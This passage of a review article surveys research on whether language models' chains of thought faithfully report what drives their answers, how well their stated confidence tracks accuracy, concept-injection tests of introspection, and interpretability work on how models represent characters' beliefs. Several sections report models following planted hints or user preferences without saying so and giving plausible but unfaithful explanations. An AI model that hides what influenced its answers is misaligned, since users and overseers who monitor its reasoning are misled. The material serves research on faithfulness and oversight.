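| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

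Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure (the hints in the first two rows). But the professor's hint has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. Models probably often mention the professor without admitting that they rely on the professor's opinion.

Young also searched for key words and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that the final answer summarises the reasoning and omits the hint along with much else.

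Outside experiments, the information that sways a model is often less obvious. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on questions where the user's preferences might affect the answer. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Information about the user's political views comes either from the user's message or from a software tool the model has called. It is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the views.

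Gema and colleagues required more than a mention of the preference. The chain of thought had to state a decision to tailor the answer to it. They then calculated how often a model followed a preference without saying so:

U = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision. If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 20 of them, then F is 0.5, V is 0.4 and U is 0.3.

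In all 15 models, V was lower when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by between 0.08 (GLM 5.2) and 0.77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). V was also lower in every model when the preference had to be inferred. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information reduced the difference in U between tools and messages in seven models, but in four of these, mainly because unstated use of the user's message became more common.

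In some of these unstated cases, the preference may not have influenced the model. Each scenario came in versions with opposite preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the preference half the time. F averaged between 0.43 and 0.58. Gema and colleagues left out questions on which the model took a firm position without any cue, but some coincidental matches could remain. If preferences from tools had less influence, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches, and V would be lower even if the models disclosed influence from both sources equally often.

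Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful explanations without them. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Both answers can't be right, so the model must have reached at least one of them for a reason it didn't give, or through a mistake hidden by its argument.

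### Incomplete explanations

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread across many units and layers, so any readable account has to leave most of it out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still be right about everything it includes.

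Researchers collected chains of thought from three small models that had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced each chain with three dots. In many of the settings they tried, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one, 60% did. The written reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, although it did not mention the hint.

They also generated many chains of thought for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one in k would mention the hint:

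1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of chains that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor's hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. With hints in metadata or in marks beside the answers, extra attempts hardly helped.

Zaman and Srivastava treat the rise as evidence that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the formula's value rises quickly even if a model rarely mentions the hint. If n is large and the hint appears in one chain out of ten, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it is about 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 0.81. A user normally reads only one chain, which would omit the hint nine times out of ten.

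Their third argument is stronger. They found that a hint can change the answer by changing which arguments the model writes in its chain of thought, even when the hint itself doesn't appear there. A reader would learn which arguments led to the answer, but not why the model wrote those arguments rather than others.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as the model's account of its own reasoning. It presents evidence that the text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. This depends on the task, because a model can adopt an answer suggested by a professor without writing out any reasoning, but may be unable to do a long calculation that way.

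### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model's written reasoning can help it solve a problem, or it can justify an answer the model had already reached. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested which was happening in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

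In one multiple-choice question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four televisions. The model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model evidently relied on the figure in its own text, even though the question still gave the right one.

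In another test, Lanham and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for its answer immediately. The table shows how strongly each change affected the answers. A score of 0 means the change never affected the answer.

| Questions | Cutting the reasoning short | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
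| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

When all the reasoning was removed, the model changed more than 60% of its answers to the algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of science questions. It could presumably answer most of the science questions without writing out any reasoning. On the logic problems, the reasoning affected many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it.

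Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text helps in ways a reader would not notice. Replacing the sentences with a row of dots, which also gives the model more computation before it answers, did not help at all. This suggests that the extra computation alone does not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the original wording did not carry hidden information the model relied on.

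Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models of every size depended more on their written reasoning when the sums were harder. A model therefore seems to depend more on its written reasoning when the task is harder for that model.

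These tests cannot show whether the written reasoning is faithful. If the answer stays the same when the text is removed, the model may still have reached it by the same steps, carried out inside the network. If the answer changes, the model used the text, but the text may still omit something important, such as a hint that influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a reader can tell from a model's chain of thought with what the model's activations reveal. For two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, they tried to predict the final answer from each point in the chain of thought in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point, interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and had another language model read the text so far and name the answer it pointed to, if any.

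On general exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the interruptions often revealed the final answer near the beginning, long before the reader could name it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". They scored it by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved as the text went on, with a score near 0 meaning that they improved together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the exam questions but only 0.012 on graduate-level science questions, where every method showed the answer becoming clearer gradually. GPT-OSS differed less between the two sets, scoring 0.435 on the exam questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

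On the exam questions, most of the text after an early answer had little effect on the final answer, even if the model was using it to check a first guess. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy, compared with only 30% on the science questions. Some of the apparent deliberation was real, since models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed substantially.

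The last steps of a long chain of reasoning may affect a model's answer less than the middle ones. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a study in which corrupting a step no longer affected the model's preference between answers after 70% to 85% of the chain. The model may have reached its conclusion by then and be restating it in the remaining sentences. The paper also cites evidence that rewarding models only for correct answers during training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy.

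Researchers can also use a model's stated reasons to predict its answers. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. For example, if a model writes that Sally will look on the table because she was out of the room, it should give a different answer when she stays and watches. This tests whether the explanation fits the model's behaviour, which is useful even to someone who doubts that the explanation describes the model's internal process.

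### How sure a model says it is

Confidence is easier to check than reasoning, because researchers can compare it with whether the answers are right. It can still go wrong in two ways. Suppose models A and B each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A reports 70% confidence every time, which matches its accuracy but doesn't help a reader tell which answers are wrong. Model B gives 99% for each right answer and 95% for each wrong one, which separates the two but greatly overstates how often it is right.

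Model A is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are right, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find its three mistakes. Model B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 97.8%. But it has perfect sensitivity, which means it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so someone who rejected every answer below 99% would avoid all its mistakes.

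The usual measure of sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A gives every answer the same number, so it scores 0.5, as random numbers would. Model B scores 1. A researcher can also easily correct model B by converting its numbers into realistic ones, but no conversion would separate model A's right answers from its wrong ones.

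According to Young's summary, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Later work has been less encouraging about the numbers that models state in words. Hou and colleagues gave 54 open models two-choice general knowledge questions and compared the results with those of 181 people.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
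| Right answers | 72.2% | 65.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Sensitivity of stated confidence | 0.714 | 0.573 |

On average, the models were more overconfident than people and less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but only 21 of the 54 models were both less accurate and more confident than people. The nine largest models that answered without reasoning first were close to the human level at telling right answers from wrong ones, though this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few models.

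The models' word probabilities were much more informative than their stated confidence. Hou and colleagues measured confidence by the probability a model gave each of the two options at the start of its answer. In 41 models with both measures for the same questions, sensitivity was 0.763 for the probabilities and 0.569 for the stated numbers. So the models had useful information about which answers were right, but did not express it well in words. Gekhman and colleagues' models also expressed it poorly when they rated their certainty as a number.

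A model's output probability can be informative without showing self-knowledge, because anyone with access to the output can read it. It also doesn't show that the model takes its own uncertainty into account. Hou and colleagues tested whether models do this by having them classify strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Gemma3 27B was right 86.7% of the time but always bet one sweet. When the researchers relabelled the bets as A and B, and then swapped the labels, most models kept choosing the same letter, so their bets reflected a bias towards one label more than confidence.

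Hou and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Kumaran and colleagues reported causal evidence that some models use their confidence to decide when to decline a question. Such a model would be acting on its uncertainty even if the confidence level it stated was wrong. This finding is compatible with the betting results, because a model may use its confidence for a familiar decision, such as whether to answer, but not in an unfamiliar game.

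### Testing for privileged access

A model may describe itself accurately without introspection. Someone who had read thousands of its answers could also say that it tends to be overconfident, or that it would answer "table" when asked about the Sally story.

Researchers can test whether a model has access to information about itself that an outside observer lacks by training a second model on the first model's behaviour and asking both to predict how the first will respond to new questions. If the first model predicts itself better, it may be using information that the second lacks. Felix Binder and colleagues reported such an advantage in 2025, but only on simple tasks. In the same year, Siyuan Song and colleagues compared models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. They found no sign of privileged access, because a model's answers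 predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

The two results may differ because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Even a clear advantage in self-prediction would not show how the model makes its predictions. A model might predict its answer by working it out in the usual way and reporting it, without examining its internal states.

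### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took a more direct approach. Lindsey put a known concept into a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. The main experiment, on several of Anthropic's Claude models, went as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a vector that represents dust.
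2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and replies.
4. Count the trial as a success only if the reply makes sense, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

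The order in the last step matters because a model that started talking about dust could read its own words and conclude that someone had injected the idea. This happened in one trial with the word "amphitheaters", where the model denied noticing anything, then used the word, called it odd and changed its answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The 20% success rate is far above 3%, and to succeed the model also had to name the right concept.

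Most trials still failed. The model usually noticed nothing when the injection was weak, and it could become absorbed in the concept or write nonsense when the injection was strong. Sometimes the injection affected the reply even though the model denied noticing it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model said it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

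To check whether an injection just makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to notice something so that it could talk about the concept, so Lindsey changed the prompt to let it choose any topic if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of trials. But when Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just two of 50 replies suggested introspection.

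Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and this dependence must not run through text the model has already written. A model that calls itself a neural network because its training included that fact meets the first condition but not the second. The fourth condition is that the model must represent that it is in the state, and not merely be more likely to produce a certain word. Injection provides good evidence for the second and third conditions, but the evidence for the fourth is indirect because Lindsey did not locate such a representation.

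In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The model was apparently checking its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant the word, so altering them could make it claim a word it had not chosen.

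Researchers have since repeated the main experiment in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds controls for a tendency to say yes in this particular setting. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained. The paper also examines whether noticing an injection and naming its content are separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites evidence from open models that they are. Models can notice that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

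Noticing an injected vector is more interesting than naming its concept. A vector for dust could lead directly to the word "dust", as in any steering experiment. But the vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so something else has to happen before the model reports one. Lindsey's results with random vectors also fit this distinction between noticing and naming. At a high enough strength, the model reported an injected thought in nine of 100 trials, although the vectors did not stand for any known concept and the words it named showed no pattern.

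*Latent Introspection* (2026) examined probabilities as well as replies and found signs of introspection in three open models. Including a document about introspection in the prompt helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The signal also weakened in the final layers of all three models, so their replies may show less introspection than can be detected in earlier layers. These replications make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to Claude, but because it varies with the wording of the prompt, a single success rate is a poor guide to how much a model can introspect.

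### People misreport the causes of their choices too

People show similar failures when they explain their own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on such explanations. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had played a part when the experimenters asked.

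The design resembles that of a planted hint. The experimenters knew of a cause that the shoppers did not report, and the shoppers gave other reasons, such as quality. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using common assumptions about why people choose things, not by observing their own thinking. As evidence, they pointed out that outside observers guessed much the same causes as the participants gave. The test for privileged access uses the same reasoning, and the participants failed that test on these tasks.

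*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) also draws parallels between unfaithful chains of thought and human rationalisation. The comparison is a good reason not to conclude that a model cannot reason just because it didn't mention a hint, since by that standard the shoppers in the stockings experiment could not reason either. But it does not make a model's explanation better evidence of how the model works. Psychologists responded to the stockings experiment by relying more on experiments that changed the suspected cause, not by trusting what people said about their choices.

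The comparison is also imperfect because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, as in the Huhulian problem. Researchers can therefore edit the chain of thought and observe the effect. A model that answers first and explains afterwards is more like the shoppers. It has also learned from a lot of human writing, including many explanations of the kind that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted.

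Nisbett and Wilson thought that people can often report the contents of their thoughts, such as what they are paying attention to, but not the processes that lead to a judgement. In Lindsey's successful trials, the model reports content by naming a concept present in its activations. These trials do not show that it could report why it chose one answer over another, and models can wrongly describe even how they do arithmetic.

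## How models keep track of beliefs inside

Models' accounts of themselves are too unreliable to show how a model works out where Sally will look. Researchers have therefore searched the activations that produce its answer for a representation of her belief, and tested whether changing that representation changes the answer.

### Probing for a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of characters' beliefs in two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They used stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. They ended each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the activations of every attention head at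 the last token. For each head, they trained one linear probe to detect whether the statement was true and another to detect whether the character would think it was true.

In Mistral, many attention heads outside the earliest layers could be used to tell whether the statement was true. Most heads predicted Noor's view of it no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

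Noor would agree that the milk is almond milk if she saw the swap, and that it is oat milk if she missed it. If the activations encoded only two separate facts, whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap, a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Probes on some attention heads did better, which is some evidence that the model had already combined the two facts into something like Noor's view.

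Zhu and colleagues then steered the models while the models answered questions about the character's belief. The steering pushed the activations in the direction that the probes associated with a false statement that the character believes.

| Model | Right when the character saw the change | Right when the character missed it | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
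| Mistral, random push | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column matters most because a push towards the outdated answer in every story would raise the scores in the third column and lower those in the second, without making the model any better at telling the two versions apart. Steering may have done only this in DeepSeek, which got hardly any more pairs right with it. Mistral got nearly twice as many pairs right, so steering must have done more there than add a bias.

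In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether such probes learn the task by themselves. They tested 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The probes fell to chance with randomly shuffled labels, but kept most of their accuracy when given only the few directions along which the activations varied most. The second check is more informative, because any probe would fall to chance when predicting random labels for stories it has not seen.

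In all the models, probes could generally read the real state of the world from the first layers onward, but the character's belief only from the middle layers onward. Larger models gave better results, and further training after pretraining helped smaller models most.

Bortoletto and colleagues also varied the prompt. They expected harm from adding ten random tokens or an irrelevant second statement, and improvement from stating the character's initial belief or specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story. Van Duijn and colleagues note that even changes that kept the meaning the same could make the character's belief harder to read from the model's activations, while the real state of the world stayed fairly easy to read. So when models fail on reworded false-belief stories, the problem may already be in the internal representation, not only in how the model turns it into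 an answer. Bortoletto and colleagues corrected some of the wrong answers by adding a single vector to the activations.

### Patching one head at a time

Probes and steering show that information about beliefs is present and can influence the answer, but they don't show which parts of the network produce it or pass it on. To find those parts, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, copy one activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the second run continue. Because the model produced the copied activation itself, the change is less artificial than steering in a chosen direction.

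A single attention head rarely changes a model's answer on its own, so researchers measure how much it shifts the odds between two answers. Suppose Alice watches Bob drive his food truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and the model is asked where she will go to find it. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the log-odds between them. If "Juniper" gets 18 and "Elm" gets 12, the log-odds are 6 in favor of "Juniper".

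The researcher now replaces one head's output with its output from a story in which Alice missed the move. The logits become 17 for "Juniper" and 14 for "Elm". With z for the original logits and z* for the patched ones, the causal mediation score is

s = (z*_Elm − z*_Juniper) − (z_Elm − z_Juniper) = (14 − 17) − (12 − 18) = 3.

The model still answers "Juniper Lane", but its odds in favour of that answer have fallen from about 400:1 to about 20:1. A score near 0 would mean the head made no difference to the choice. Researchers have used the same score to study how models complete abstract patterns.

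### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account so far of how language models track beliefs internally, in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B and wrote short stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container, such as Bob filling a jar with beer and then Carla filling a cup with coffee. Neither character knows what the other has done unless the story says so. The correct answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is therefore "coffee", while the correct answer to the same question about Bob is "unknown".

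Attention only carries information forward, so a model has to process a story without using the questions that come after it. Prakash and colleagues found that the model handles this with a mechanism they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. It places one copy, the address, beside some stored information, the payload. It carries the other copy, the pointer, to the place where it will need that information. When the two copies match, attention retrieves the payload.

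In Llama-3-70B, the labels record the order in which things appear in the story. For the question about Carla's cup, the process runs roughly like this:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the characters' names and the containers mark Bob and the jar as first, and Carla and the cup as second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of the labels for Carla and the cup sit at the word "coffee", next to a label that marks coffee as the second drink.
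3. By layer 34, other copies of the labels for Carla and the cup have reached the last token of the question. They match the copies at "coffee", and the model retrieves the label "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that label to fetch the word "coffee" itself.

This account leads to an odd prediction, which Prakash and colleagues tested by patching. They wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so that the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the last token from this story into the model's run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the word itself had already reached the last token. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer".

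At that stage the last token should hold only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer, so the model should answer "beer" even though that is the right answer to neither question. A model that carried the answer word forward, or that had memorised an answer for each story, would have no way to produce "beer".

Some stories also state who can see whom, as in "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Prakash and colleagues found a third lookback for these stories. They copied activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't, and checked whether the answer about him changed from "unknown" to the drink Carla had poured. It did when they copied the activations at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23, or those at the question and answer after layer 31. In between, the answer changed only when they copied both together, as one would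 expect if a label at the sentence has to match a label at the question.

Characters in these stories are either informed or ignorant, and none holds a false belief like Sally's. The researchers also found the mechanism in BigToM stories, and in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. But they studied only questions that the model answered correctly, so their findings don't directly explain its failures.

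### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

A photograph can be out of date, much as a belief can. If someone photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue and Bob then moves the truck, the photograph still shows it there. Psychologists use such stories as controls because they have the same structure as a false-belief task but don't require reasoning about a mind. In people, an area called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence that part of the brain is dedicated to thinking about minds.

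In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for a similar specialisation in language models. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated part of the work on Gemma-2-27B. Besides beliefs and photographs, they used short Python programs.

| Task | The old value is correct | The new value is correct |
|---|---|---|
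| Belief | Alice drives off before Bob moves the truck | Alice watches Bob move the truck |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before the move | Someone photographs the truck after the move |
| Python | b = a.copy(), then a changes | b = a, then a changes |

In Python, "a.copy()" creates a separate list that stays the same when a changes. "b = a" only gives the same list a second name, so any change to a also appears in b. In the left-hand column, the belief, photograph or copy no longer matches the current state of things, which Sahin and colleagues call divergence.

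One experiment used pairs of prompts to distinguish attention heads that detect when a belief diverges from reality from heads that supply the answer. In one story, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. She believes the truck is on Elm Avenue in both stories, so copying a head that carries only the answer from the first story to the second should change nothing. Copying a head that signals an outdated belief should make the model favour Juniper Lane, the old location in the second story. Other pairs changed only the answer, or changed both the answer and whether the belief was outdated.

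The researchers calculated the mediation score for each of the model's 1,920 heads, using three scenarios and 129 to 198 prompt pairs for each combination of conditions. In the belief stories, the main group of divergence heads was in layers 29 to 35, and the main group of answer heads was in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads were both divergence heads and answer heads. Across all heads, the divergence and answer scores correlated at just 0.21.

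If the model builds its answer from these two parts, a head's effect when both change should be close to the sum of its effects when each changes alone. The sum correlated at 0.98 with the effects of the combined change, compared with 0.81 for divergence alone and 0.72 for the answer alone. In Gemma, the sum's correlation was 0.99. The active layers alone do not explain the match. When the researchers set negative scores to zero and shuffled the heads within each layer, the correlation never rose above 0.45, compared with 0.97 without shuffling.

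Mostly the same heads mattered in the other two tasks. The divergence scores for beliefs correlated more strongly with those for copied lists in Python (0.87) than with those for photographs (0.76).

Heads with similar scores may still send different signals, so Sahin and colleagues also steered 22 of the divergence heads. For each head and task, they calculated the average difference between the head's outputs on prompts with and without divergence. They then applied these differences as steering directions on belief stories and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other location, compared with a random push of the same size.

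| Where the direction came from | Shift in belief answers |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 20.9 logits |
| Photographs | 23.2 logits |
| Python | 15.6 logits |

These shifts are very large, since even 15.6 logits multiplies the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by about six million. Pushing the opposite way moved the preference in the opposite direction, and assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect. The photograph directions had a larger effect than the belief directions, even though the researchers had calculated the belief directions from the same prompts they used for testing.

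The simplest explanation for both results is that the model has a general mechanism for registering when a stored version of something no longer matches the current one. Reliance on memorised Sally stories, or their usual plot, would not explain why the same heads matter in a program with no characters and no plot. And if the model used a mechanism only for minds, a direction calculated from photographs should not change its answers about where Alice will go.

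Transfer to photograph and Python prompts was weaker. On photograph prompts, belief directions had 68% of the effect of photograph directions, and Python directions had 23%. On Python prompts, belief directions had 36% of the effect of Python directions, and photograph directions had 39%. Each task may therefore use some machinery of its own as well as what the tasks share. Sahin and colleagues accept that their experiments may have missed circuits specific to beliefs. They add that the model could be following a learned template, though it would have to be abstract enough to cover photographs and code.

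The outdated answer in the stories is always the location mentioned first, so the heads might signal position rather than divergence. To test this, the researchers used filler text in a set of Python prompts to put the correct answer at exactly the same position whether b was a copy or a second name. The heads kept 89% to 99% of their usual effect. But the old value still came before the new one in every prompt, so the heads could still be signalling "use the earlier of the two". Stories that mention the new location first, as half of Trott and colleagues' passages do, would be a good further test.

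In another Python experiment, the outputs of the "divergence heads" depended on whether a list was a copy, even when the question was about an element that nobody had changed. The name may therefore be imprecise, since a copied list can differ from the original in its first element and still match it in the second. If belief stories work the same way, the model would mark all of Sally's beliefs about the room as out of date after Anne moves the sandwich, even when the question is about a lamp that nobody has touched.

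How the divergence signal leads to an answer is less certain. Sahin and colleagues propose that it determines which location the later heads read from. To test this, they calculated the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories just before the main group of answer heads, and added or subtracted it. Those heads then attended more to the other location, as predicted, but the model's answer often did not change. At the strength they chose, the model switched to the old location in 31.1% of the stories where Alice had seen the move, and to the new location in only 5.3% of those where she had missed it.

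The proposal fits well with lookbacks, because the divergence signal might determine whether the model needs the stored or the current value, and a lookback might then fetch the right word. Sahin and colleagues suggest this as a hypothesis, but nobody has yet traced both steps in one experiment.

### One slot for values and a switch for perspectives

In Sahin and colleagues' stories, the model has to work out whether Alice's belief is out of date. When a text states both the belief and the truth, the model instead has to keep the two apart. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this problem in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

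The method searches for a small set of directions in the activations such that swapping only the component along them between two texts gives the answer from the other text. The component found for the believed colour worked almost as well on questions about the real colour, keeping 95% of its effect on the belief questions in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. It therefore seems to be a general slot for a value, with nothing marking the value as a belief.

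The distinction appeared at the question. The researchers took activations from a similar text about a character's belief about a different object in a different colour, say a green bowl. They inserted a small component of these activations into a question that the model would otherwise have answered with the cup's real colour. The model instead answered with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never with "green". The component, which the researchers call a router, evidently directs the model to read the believed value, whatever that value is.

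A separate router handled reality, and using the wrong router recovered at most 28% of the effect. Removing the matching router from OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 0% on beliefs and from 100% to 2.2% on reality, while removing a random component barely lowered accuracy.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the colour word's activations identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. Yet the value component at that word shifted answers about both the belief and reality, so the part of the activations that controlled the answer did not depend on which sentence the word came from.

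Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs the text states with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. The models stored both kinds in largely the same slot. In base models, a component trained on one kind had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other kind as on its own. Only the inferred beliefs depended on who could see what. Reversing which of two painters the character had watched changed 99% of the inferred beliefs in Qwen2.5-7B and none of the stated ones.

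Two separate routers may be compatible with the single divergence signal that Sahin and colleagues could push in either direction. The routers respond to whether the question asks what Anna thinks or what is true, while the divergence signal responds to whether Alice saw the move in the story. A model could need the routers to choose the perspective and the signal to work out what that perspective contains.

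In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same three researchers extended the idea beyond beliefs. A cup can also have one colour in reality and another in a painting, yesterday, or "if things were different". They trained a component to control one of these contexts and applied it unchanged to the others. If c is the share of answers it changes in a new context, o the share it changes in its own, and r the share changed by a random component of the same size, then the transfer index is

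T = (c − r) / (o − r).

If c = 0.8, o = 1 and r = 0.3, T is about 0.71. T averaged 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism, and Falcon3's three runs fell on both sides of it. All three models have only about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers' other paper found that models of this size could not reliably infer a belief from what a character had seen. The shared mechanism therefore applies to beliefs that the text states, and it may not extend to beliefs that a model has to infer.

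Another result in the companion paper bears on whether a model's statements report the information it uses. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule under which blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. One component always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who got the object. Another always changed who got the object but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The model could thus name one colour while applying the rule to another. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where the component for the reported colour also changed who got the object about half the time.

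### Theory of mind and pragmatics

A model with a general mechanism for handling outdated information could also have one specifically for social reasoning. *On Emergent Social World Models* tested whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics. People often need theory of mind for pragmatics. For example, to recognise that "Lovely weather" is ironic when it is raining, a listener has to consider what the speaker thinks of the rain.

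Across 48 open models, scores on theory of mind and pragmatics had a correlation of 0.68. Because better models tend to do better at most things, the researchers also compared how well theory-of-mind scores and general language test scores predicted pragmatics scores. Theory-of-mind scores were the better predictor.

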